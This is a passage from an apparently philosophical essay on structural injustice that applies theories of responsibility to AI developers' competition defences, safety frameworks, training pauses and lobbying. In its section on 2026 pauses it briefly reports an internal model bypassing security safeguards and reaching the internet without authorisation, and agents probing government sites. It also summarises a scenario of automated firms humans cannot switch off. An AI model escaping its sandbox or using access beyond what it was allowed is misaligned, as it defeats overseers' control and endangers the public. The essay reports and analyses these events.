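- Interest is an agent's stake in changing it. Victims have the greatest interest, and Young thought they should perhaps take the lead, partly because they understand the problem best.
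- Collective ability is access to a union, an association or some other body through which people can act together.

A large AI developer has much power over how its suppliers treat workers, and it benefits from low labor costs. An individual customer has little power but may belong to a union or professional body that could press for change.

Critics find these grounds too vague. Guljar quotes Barry and Ferracioli's complaint that the grounds leave responsibility with "everyone in general and no one in particular". Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, adds that the grounds can conflict. For example, countries that export fossil fuels have power and privilege in relation to climate change, but they also have a financial interest in leaving things as they are. Guljar replies that people need practical judgement, and that no formula could tell each individual what to do. That is a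 fair answer for a shopper or a voter, but a less satisfactory one for a regulator dealing with a company, because a company with an unspecified duty to "help" can claim that almost any small step fulfils it.

### Nussbaum's objection

In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected to one of its main claims, that responsibility for structural injustice involves no guilt. She argued that if a person ought to help change an unjust process and does nothing, then once the time for acting has passed, "she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". Otherwise, people could keep doing nothing and never be blamed for it. An AI company that should have set up a system for reporting dangerous incidents this year, but did not, would then merely have the same responsibility next year.

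Young's practical objection to blame was that it makes people defensive and leads them to blame one another, when change requires them to cooperate. In her defense, Guljar argues that people can be moved by the question of what they want to build as well as by fear of guilt, that campaigns can put public pressure on powerful agents whether or not those agents feel guilty, and that unions and coalitions can force individuals to do their part if they refuse. These arguments show that Young's model leaves room for pressure, but they do not show that an agent who ignored its responsibility did nothing wrong.

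The political theorist Jude Browne gives a different reply in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), a collection she edited with Maeve McKeown. She imagines Rosa, who rents a house in London because she has to live near her work. Rosa's rent contributes remotely to a housing market that leaves other people homeless. But Rosa is connected just as remotely to thousands of other injustices, and if people were guilty of every such injustice they failed to fight, nobody could ever fulfil their duties. Browne therefore treats the responsibility as "imperfect", which leaves people to decide where they can do the most good.

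Her reply is convincing for Rosa, but much less so for a company that dominates a market. Such a company stands out on Young's own grounds of power and privilege, and the injustice in question may come from its main business. Beck takes Nussbaum's side for a related reason. Young admitted that people "can and should be criticised" for taking no action or too little, and Beck sees no reason why this criticism could never include blame. Since there are many ways to contribute to change, it is usually unreasonable to blame someone for omitting one particular step, but it can be reasonable to blame them for doing nothing or for lobbying to make matters worse.

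There is little evidence in this debate on whether blame discourages cooperation. Guljar cites psychological research suggesting that guilt and shame often make people withdraw or shift the blame. Barry and Ferracioli answer that the campaign against sweatshops mobilised ordinary citizens by blaming large companies such as Nike. Guljar cites the same campaign in support of Young, because it did not rely on making every shopper feel guilty. These readings are compatible, and together they suggest that a campaign can blame a powerful company while asking its customers for help without blaming them.

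### McKeown on agents with more room

McKeown accepts much of Young's theory but thinks Young neglects power. In her chapter of the 2024 collection, she draws on the sociologist Margaret Archer, who argues that structures exist before the people who act within them and influence their choices by attaching disadvantages to the options, without compelling them. A landlord can charge less than the market rate, but loses money by doing so. Sandy could campaign for tenants' rights, but she might then get a bad reference and find it harder to rent anywhere.

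McKeown concludes that powerful agents have more "elbow room", or room for choice, a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They have more resources to cope with the consequences of acting differently, and their actions are more likely to change the structure.

McKeown, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, argues that an agent's power depends on the support of others. A teacher's grades matter to a student only because parents, universities and employers act on them. A landlord's power to evict depends on courts and police. Wartenberg calls the supporting group a "social alignment". For an AI company, it would include the investors who fund it, the businesses that buy its products and the governments that give it contracts. An investigator who examines only the company will miss others who could withdraw their support.

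McKeown then divides structural injustice into three types:

- It is pure when the injustice is unintended and unforeseeable, and no agent has the capacity to remedy it.
- It is avoidable when the unjust outcome is foreseeable and there are agents with the capacity to remedy it, but they fail to do so.
- It is deliberate when powerful agents intend the unjust outcome because they benefit from it, and perpetuate it although they have the capacity to remedy it.

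McKeown classes Sandy's case as avoidable. In American housing courts, about 90% of landlords have lawyers and about 90% of tenants do not. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond's account of a legal aid programme that ran in the South Bronx from 2005 to 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases. It is unclear how much the programme achieved without knowing how many of those families would have kept their homes anyway, but it shows that a government had something it could try. McKeown classes sweatshops as deliberate, because clothing companies lobby and set weak standards to keep labour cheap.

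She doubts that any pure cases exist. Her best candidate is climate change, since stopping it may require a different economic system that no single agent could create, but she thinks companies and states could do far more even there. She holds agents morally responsible if they could relieve an injustice and fail to, or if they deliberately maintain it. Young, by contrast, held that everyone connected to the injustice has a responsibility to address it but is not to blame for it.

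The three definitions leave a gap that matters for AI. Suppose everyone can foresee a dangerous race, but no single company or government can stop it. The injustice is not pure, because it is foreseeable. It is avoidable only if agents who would have to act together to stop it count as having the capacity to do so. A company that defends itself by citing competition is in effect claiming to be in this situation. To answer it, a critic has to identify something the company could have done alone, or show that it refused to act with others.

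### What counts as deliberate

Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, admires McKeown's work but finds that she does not analyse the idea of intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes what people intend from what they do intentionally. Someone who foresees an unwanted side effect and goes ahead anyway brings it about intentionally, without intending it. If "deliberate" covers foreseen side effects, nearly every avoidable injustice that benefits a powerful agent becomes deliberate, but if it doesn't, a company can escape the label by saying, perhaps truthfully, that it took no pleasure in anyone's suffering.

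One way to distinguish deliberate harm from avoidable harm is to ask whether the agent's plan would still work without the harm. A clothing company that depends on very low wages would have to change its business if its workers became able to demand more. Its plan relies on their weak position, so it is fair to call the harm deliberate. An AI company that shortens its safety tests to release a product early would still achieve its aim if the product turned out to be harmless. It accepts a risk that its plan does not need, so any resulting harm is better described as avoidable, though the company's conduct may still be reckless.

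Bufacchi also worries that bringing intention back removes what was distinctive about structural injustice, which is that it does not depend on any person's bad will. This would happen if an account of a harm became a list of villains. But powerful agents who maintain an unjust arrangement still work through laws, markets and other people's habits, and an account can describe both the agents and these structures. Beck cites Hannah Arendt, who held, writing about people who served the Nazi regime, that a court cannot shift responsibility "from man to system", but must still consider the system among the circumstances in which the person acted. Such circumstances may reduce someone's guilt without removing it.

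### Browne on harms that nobody can trace

Browne goes in the opposite direction from McKeown, toward a stricter definition. She takes Young's remark that nobody can trace structural injustice to particular agents and makes it the defining feature. A harm is then structural only so far as it results from countless legitimate, everyday actions whose separate effects cannot be established. Anything that can be traced to particular agents belongs under liability, however much social conditions contributed to it. Browne therefore objects when other philosophers list human trafficking and police misconduct as structural injustices, because these wrongs have identifiable wrongdoers, even if poverty made the victims easier to exploit.

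She thinks the boundary can move. Fifty years ago people did not know they were changing the climate. As scientists learned to connect emissions with damage, actions that had been untraceable became matters of moral responsibility, and some could then become matters of law. She mentions that machine learning may similarly reveal previously invisible consequences of behaviour. The boundary can also move the other way, as when an organisation hands decisions to a neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

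Some injustices may never be traceable to a culprit, and Browne thinks governments should act on them anyway. In *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, Browne (2025) applies this argument to the governance of technology, where she finds that most thinking is still about liability. She acknowledges that drawing a sharper line between liability and structural injustice goes against the current trend.

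Part of Browne's disagreement with McKeown is about words. If a company underpays workers through a contractor and could easily have paid them more, McKeown would call the injustice avoidable or deliberate, and Browne would treat the part that can be traced to the company as a matter of liability. Both would hold the company responsible. But when Browne calls a harm "structural", she implies that nobody can be found liable for it, while McKeown may be using the word to accuse someone.

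The rest of the disagreement is about conduct that harms a population but cannot be linked to a particular victim. A city that refuses to fund legal aid may cause a predictable number of evictions, although no one can prove that Sandy's was among them. Whether the city is responsible depends on whether responsibility requires a link to the individual case or only a reliable estimate of the total. Courts have sometimes accepted a looser link, as in market-share liability, which divides damages among manufacturers according to their sales.

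Browne's definition also has a perverse consequence when powerful agents control the evidence. A company that keeps poor records, or keeps good ones secret, makes its own contribution harder to trace, which could turn a wrong into a structural injustice for which nobody is liable. Barry and Macdonald (2016), in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, consider what an agent could have learned with reasonable effort as well as what it knew, and suggest that its responsibilities may include learning to monitor its own effects. On this view, an AI company could be at fault for not keeping the logs that would have shown what its product did.

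### Ten people, a rock and fifty million switches

Young's case against liability relied partly on a test of causation. She wrote that an agent is liable only if the harm would not have occurred, or would have been smaller, without the agent's action. Barry and Macdonald reply with an example in which ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car, although any five could have moved it. If one person had stayed at home, the other nine would still have crushed the car. By Young's test, no individual is liable, and the owner of the car has no claim against anyone.

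Courts can avoid that result by holding the ten jointly and severally liable, which means that the owner can claim the whole loss from any one of them, who may then ask the others to contribute. Barry and Ferracioli describe a test of causation that supports this. An action counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Any five pushers can move the rock but four cannot, so each of the ten is a necessary part of a sufficient group and therefore a cause.

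The example shows that one common structural reply, "The others would have done it without us," excuses none of the pushers, even though it may be true of each of them. An AI company usually has an even weaker excuse because its withdrawal would reduce the risk at least a little, as in the case of the five firms building a dangerous system.

Barry and Macdonald argue that an agent that causes harm is liable only if it also failed to take proper care. They propose an extended version of liability, under which an agent is responsible even for harm it did not want, if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and could have avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice.

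Browne agrees that all ten pushers are liable, and says that Young would have agreed too. In her view, pushing a rock to crush a car is an ordinary wrong, not the kind of action that produces structural injustice. But Barry and Macdonald do not say that the ten meant to crush the car, and their test does not require intent. If the pushers are liable merely because they should have seen the car, the same reasoning can apply to companies going about lawful business.

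Browne quotes an example from Andrea Sangiovanni in which a torture machine is connected to fifty million switches, each of which also turns on the lights in somebody's house. No single switch makes a noticeable difference to the victim's pain, but together they cause agony. Each person knows that they contribute a tiny amount, but nobody can light their house without doing so, and the only way to stop is for people to organise and rewire the network. Sangiovanni argues that if people have reasonable alternatives and remain indifferent, their indifference is objectionable because it treats the victim as an inferior.

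Browne replies that torture is far from the normal conditions Young had in mind, and that the wires make the connection easy to trace. She also describes the people as ignorant at first and says some common-sense changes to the lighting would solve the problem. Neither description fits the version she quotes, in which the people know what they are doing and have to rebuild a network together. The need for collective action makes the example more like Young's cases than Browne allows. Her point about tracing is stronger, because Rosa cannot trace a connection from her rent to a particular homeless person.

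The example supports a limited kind of blame. Condemning someone for turning on a light would be harsh when the alternative is to sit in the dark. It is much easier to condemn someone who knows about the victim and refuses to join the effort to rewire the network, or even to sign a petition for it. As in Nussbaum's objection, the fault lies in failing to act on a forward-looking responsibility.

Sangiovanni's story also contains no electricity company. If one company owned the network, knew about the machine and could afford to disconnect it, most people would first ask why the company had left it connected, and only then discuss the fifty million householders. Critics of structural accounts often feel that writers on AI leave out a comparable actor, one that knows about the danger and could stop it.

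### Critch and Russell's decision tree

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort the large-scale risks of AI by accountability. They borrow a method from safety engineers, who start with a failure they want to prevent and divide its possible causes into branches that cover every possibility. Critch and Russell create the branches by asking whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. This produces six types of risk, five of which depend on what the creators of a technology intended and whether the technology serves those intentions.

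The remaining type, diffusion of responsibility, covers harms from technology for which no single institution is primarily responsible. Their real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They also tell a fictional story in which companies hand over more and more management to AI because those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, and by the time people realise that this "production web" is using up land, water and oxygen, they depend on it too much to switch it off.

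The tree helps investigators find risks they would miss if they looked only for a single bad actor or faulty system. Critch and Russell also conclude from the diffuse type that inspecting companies one at a time will not be enough, and that regulators need to see how the systems interact.

The category of diffuse responsibility is less useful for deciding who is at fault, because many institutions can each be partly responsible, as the rock pushers are, even when none is *primarily* responsible. In the fictional story, boards of directors go on running companies whose activities they can no longer check, which looks like a failure of care by each board. Critch and Russell also draw a comparison with the fossil fuel industry, which they say is hard to shut down or regulate because oil companies have interfered with regulation. In McKeown's terms, that interference is deliberate conduct by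 identifiable agents, even though it appears in a discussion of diffuse responsibility. So anyone who places an AI harm in this category still has to assess each actor's responsibility.

### A sorting procedure

The arguments so far can be combined into a procedure for deciding who remains responsible:

1. List the actors and what each did or failed to do. Include the investors, customers and governments whose support gave the others their power.
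2. For each actor, look for evidence that connects its conduct to the harm, alone or jointly with others. The harm need not have depended on that actor. If evidence is missing, find out whether the actor should have kept it.
3. Ask whether each connected actor could have foreseen the harm and avoided contributing at a cost it could reasonably bear. If so, it has to answer for its past conduct. The fault is graver if its plans depended on the victims' weakness and it worked to preserve that weakness.
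4. Give everyone who takes part in the process a share of the work of changing it, according to power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Set powerful actors a definite task and a date, so that failure can count against them later.
5. Go through the steps again when new evidence makes an untraceable contribution traceable.

Suppose an AI developer buys labelled training data through two layers of contractors, and the workers who label it look at violent images all day for less than a living wage. A contractor that withholds wages is liable in the ordinary way, but one that pays badly because it is nearly bankrupt may have a partial excuse, like the factory owners in Young's example.

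The developer sets the price and the deadline, and it can easily foresee how they will affect the labellers' pay. If wages were 6% of the final price, as in the clothing trade, doubling them would add only 6% to that price. The developer's accounts would show whether its labelling costs are similarly small. If they are, the injustice is avoidable, and it becomes deliberate if the developer moves the contract elsewhere whenever workers organise.

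The government may be responsible too. Guljar draws on the work of the labour lawyer Virginia Mantouvalou, who argues that states often pass laws that look legitimate but create the vulnerability that employers exploit. A state that leaves contract workers outside its minimum wage law knows, or ought to know, that employers will exploit them. The product's users share the responsibility to press for change, though they have not wronged the workers merely by using it.

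Job loss is harder to classify. If a thousand companies each replace a few employees with AI, a dismissed worker knows who dismissed them but cannot trace the disappearance of similar jobs everywhere else to any one employer. Browne's description fits this part of the harm well.

Jonathan Wolff, in his chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, holds that a structural harm is an injustice only if there is an identifiable reason for calling it one. Workers who receive generous severance pay and soon find other work have a weaker claim than workers who lose their homes. An employer who dismisses people lawfully and fairly may have done nothing blameworthy. A government can use taxes, benefits and training programmes to prepare for large losses, so its failure to prepare is avoidable once it has good evidence that they are coming. A developer that sells its product as a replacement for staff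 while lobbying against support for those staff bears more responsibility than one that only sells the product.

When developers weaken safety testing, who is responsible depends on how the harm came about. Suppose three developers all shorten their tests in the same spring, and one of the products injures people through a flaw that the longer test would have caught. That product's developer is the obvious candidate for liability. Its two rivals did not cause these injuries, although they may have been just as careless and a regulator could penalise them for breaking a testing rule. If the injuries instead came from the three products interacting, as the algorithms did in the flash crash, all three developers are like the people pushing the rock.

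The list should also include governments that could have required the same test of everyone, and investors who made funding depend on an early release. The developer's injured customers had little power over the tests and probably couldn't have known about them. This does not settle whether the developer is to blame, because it may still raise a competition defence.

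## Testing the claim that competition left no choice

A developer that raises a competition defence makes a factual claim, namely that it had no acceptable alternative. Four questions help an investigator check it:

1. What options did the actor have? Racing and quitting are rarely the only two. A company can delay one product, release it to a few customers, leave out a risky feature, seek an agreement with rivals, or ask a legislature to bind everyone.
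2. What would each option have cost the actor in money, time, staff and market position?
3. What did the actor know at the time about the danger, the alternatives and its rivals' plans?
4. Has the actor worked to change the pressure it complains of, or to keep it?

Suppose a developer cut a safety test from eight weeks to two because it expected a rival to launch first, and the product then injured people. If the developer could have sold the product to a small group of customers while the test continued, losing only a few weeks' revenue, its claim that it had no choice fails, however often it has called for regulation. If every alternative would have bankrupted the company, the claim has some force, and the company's record on regulation starts to matter. A company that asked for a law requiring eight weeks of testing from everyone tried to reduce the competitive pressure, whereas one that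 lobbied against such a law helped create the pressure it now cites. Similarly, under the US Model Penal Code, someone who recklessly brought about an emergency cannot plead necessity against a charge of recklessness.

A company's ignorance can weaken its claim that competition left it no choice. If it never noticed a danger, it cannot say that competition forced it to accept that danger. It also has little basis for saying that a rival would have gone ahead anyway if it never tried to find out what the rival was planning.

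Barry and Macdonald ask whether an agent could have avoided contributing to a harm without great sacrifice. It seems reasonable to expect a larger sacrifice when the possible harm to other people is larger. Losing a month's sales hurts a company, but few people would accept it as an excuse for a serious risk to life.

### Policies that mention rivals

Companies sometimes prepare a competition defence in advance. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. The update said OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective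 than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as the market gets more dangerous. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and its only rival has a 40% chance. If the firm loosens its safeguards until its own chance is 35%, still below the rival's, the total risk rises from 52% to 61%. With four such rivals, the same decision raises the total from about 90% to about 92%. The firm could sincerely say that this increase was not meaningful, but if the disaster would kill a million people, it means about 19,000 more expected deaths.

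The condition that a company stay more protective than its rival has a related weakness, because the least careful company in the market sets the minimum for every company with such a clause. One reckless release could lead several firms to loosen their safeguards in turn, each judging that its own change added little risk.

OpenAI itself judges all this. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Neither is an outside forum of the kind that Bovens's definition of accountability suggests. The promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is therefore the most useful of the four, because it would give journalists, regulators and courts an occasion to ask about the other three.

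A fair argument for the clause is that a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, so a policy without such a clause is not necessarily stricter in practice. OpenAI also gave critics a standard to hold it to by publishing its conditions.

Other developers have used similar wording. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 noted that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the ground that doing so would add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated the measures it would take alone from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also describes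 some measures as recommendations to the industry, and says the company's own adoption of them depends partly on what others do.

All three companies reserved the right to be less careful if their rivals were. Only Anthropic's 2024 note paired this exception with a promise to work on the competitive pressure itself, which is relevant to the fourth question.

### What it cost to stop

In 2026 two of the leading developers stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months.

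On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had preceded the decision. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models.

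These decisions partly answer whether the companies had options, since each could stop for a time and did. Amodei's own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also supports the critics who say that developers have choices. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

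The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The defence that competition left no choice depends on the claim that a pause is infeasible. Calling a pause undesirable expresses a preference for continuing, which Amodei holds because he believes AI has great benefits and can be built safely, and because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. A company may defend that preference on its merits, but only the last reason is about competition. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which implies that Anthropic can stop, whatever the rest of the industry does.

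The competitive harm from slowing down is harder to establish. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half its lead.

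Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest such sale on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares had then slipped below their initial price of $83. On the morning of the announcement they rose by about 8% to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news, including a legislative programme. Still, a company arguing that investors would punish any delay would now have to explain this case.

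Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it was "safety-washing", since the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the announcement was so public that an employee would probably expose a sham. A third pointed to the transfer of staff and the spending on security as signs of a real sacrifice. Outsiders could decide between these explanations with the original training schedule and a record of how Anthropic used its computers in November and December.

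### How little one company's delay may change

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the development of AI, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

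Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. Its staff could keep looking for better methods with the models they already had, and rivals could continue all their work. A delay to one run therefore delays the field's progress by much less.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

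| Measure | What it would delay | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout rapid progress | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
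| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of figures come from the same family of models, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also warns that the medians for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock say the effects are modest because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

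In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used that time for alignment work. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not add that much time.

Both sides in the dispute over structural accounts can use this record, and their claims can both be true. Critics can say that companies which once called the race irresistible have now stopped parts of their work and survived. Defenders can reply that a six-week stop by a leading company delayed the danger by less than three days, so condemning or praising one company will not make the public safe.

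If a developer now claims that competition left it no time for a two-week safety test, the 2026 pauses make that defence look very weak. They are poor evidence against the larger claim that it could not stop competing altogether, because a company that can stop for 11 days, or delay one training run for six weeks, may not be able to stop for a year.

However, the estimate of two to three days measures only how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. It does not measure how much better protected the weights are afterwards, which was one of the delay's main purposes, or whether the delay influences rivals by example. Amodei relies heavily on such influence in what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread because job candidates and customers ask for them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell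 the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account, but a researcher could check it by dating when each company adopted each practice.

### The careful racer's argument

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if another company does. If Anthropic stopped and the others did not, that chance would fall by 20 percentage points. On these numbers, it makes sense for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop first.

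The argument is valid within limits, but it depends on the company's own judgment that it is more careful than its rivals. A rival that judges itself just as favorably will reach the same conclusion, and each company will then race to protect the world from the other. An investigator should ask for evidence of greater care that outsiders can check, such as test results, security audits and records of launches the company delayed.

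The arithmetic also treats the other companies' speed as fixed, which Amodei acknowledges it is not. He writes that a race to the top works better from the front, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues more bluntly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. He considers this a bad trade-off, arguing that even the best current safety practice is woefully inadequate and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that a race to the top works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully.

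A company that says competition left it no choice may have helped to create the pressure it describes. If Anthropic's models push OpenAI to move faster, and OpenAI's models do the same to Anthropic, each company can truthfully say that it faces pressure from the other, but neither can describe that pressure as wholly external.

### What companies admit to knowing

Amodei has written about the race at length, so he clearly knows about it. Most large companies have written far less. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from every company. The sample consisted of the top 100 companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model coded passages that recognised any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and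 risk.

Saeri and colleagues compared these acknowledgements with expert ratings from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts had rated how responsible different kinds of company were for addressing each risk, considering their obligation to lead, their ability to help and their part in causing the harm. Companies did not appear to be any more likely to acknowledge a risk when the experts thought them especially responsible for addressing it.

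The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The experts had placed "competitive dynamics", the risk that developers or states race to deploy AI and so release unsafe systems, among the most severe risks. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, and the weighted figures imply that only one of the 100 smaller companies did.

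If one of the large developers later says that the race forced it to release a product early, critics could ask why its public reports never mentioned the race as a danger. Either the company did not recognise the danger, and so can hardly have weighed its alternatives carefully, or it did recognise it and kept quiet about a pressure that it now presents as overwhelming.

Silence in a company report does not prove ignorance. Alphabet is among the 100 companies, and its subsidiary Google DeepMind warned of a race to the bottom in a 2025 safety plan, so at least some people there knew of the risk. Lawyers may advise a company against naming a risk in case an injured customer quotes the document in court. Most of the documents also predate the autumn of 2026, when the subject became much more prominent. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because Saeri and colleagues sampled only companies that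 were publicly traded in December 2025.

Saeri and colleagues suggest a structural explanation. Companies tend to report the risks that affect their own finances and neglect those that harm markets, institutions and the public. Racing is one of the neglected risks, because a company that cuts its safety tests gains the sales while other people bear part of the danger.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

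A company that competition keeps from slowing down alone can still ask for a rule that slows everyone, and several have done so. In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting Sam Altman of OpenAI raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals. It adds that agreement might be hard to reach.

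Employees as well as company leaders made the request. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter from the summer of 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. With so many signatures, it would be difficult for any of these companies to say later that nobody inside had raised the problem.

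Agreements between rivals carry a legal risk. Amodei described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support, and asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

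The suit makes it harder for developers to reach agreements with rivals, but leaves other options open. US competition law restricts agreements between competitors, but it does not forbid a company from delaying its own product, and it generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law. A developer could therefore cite the suit to explain why it did not sign a pact with its rivals, but not why it shortened its own tests. Altman's remark also weakens broader uses of the legal excuse, since he heads a rival firm facing the same law and thought much of the work could go ahead.

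Critics suspect that calls for restraint serve those who make them. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 "also reads as a positioning statement". In September, Amodei himself mentioned accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A slowdown could plausibly benefit a leading firm. Limiting the rate of progress may preserve the existing ranking of companies, and expensive audits burden a small competitor more than a company that has just raised $81 billion.

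This suspicion could be checked against a leaked bill. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

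Amodei's November essay takes a stronger position on each of these points. It calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Under its proposals, the government could use a defined administrative process to block the release, or even the internal training, of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

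The change has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may ask for less in private than in public. Comparing its next draft for Congress with the essay would show which. The text a company's lobbyists give legislators is better evidence of whether it has worked to change competitive pressure than anything its chief executive publishes.

Amodei's main answer to the charge of self-interest is that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its principles. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests, but adds that at other times it does not. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, while Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. A cynic would say that he wants the law to require what he will not do voluntarily, but the gap could also come from fear of being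 overtaken. The race models predict that a company with that fear would do a little alone and ask for a rule that requires more of everyone.

Motive is therefore a poor test. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would bind the company that proposes it, how much it would disadvantage that company relative to its rivals, and whether an outsider could enforce it. The waiting period is fairly demanding by that standard, because the company with the most capable model gives up the most by leaving it idle. Amodei also wants existing liability law to remain in force, so that a company that failed to take reasonable care would be liable for the resulting harm even if it had complied with every AI regulation. Someone who expected to argue in court that competition left no choice would have reason to ask for weaker liability.

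### Governments that set out to win

Governments also claim that competition left them no choice, usually by pointing to one another. They have more choice than companies do, because they can change the rules under which their own companies compete.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which presents AI as a contest for global dominance and compares it to the space race. The plan recommends that federal agencies steer AI-related funds away from states whose AI regulations they consider burdensome. An executive order of December 2025 again described a race with adversaries, and instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

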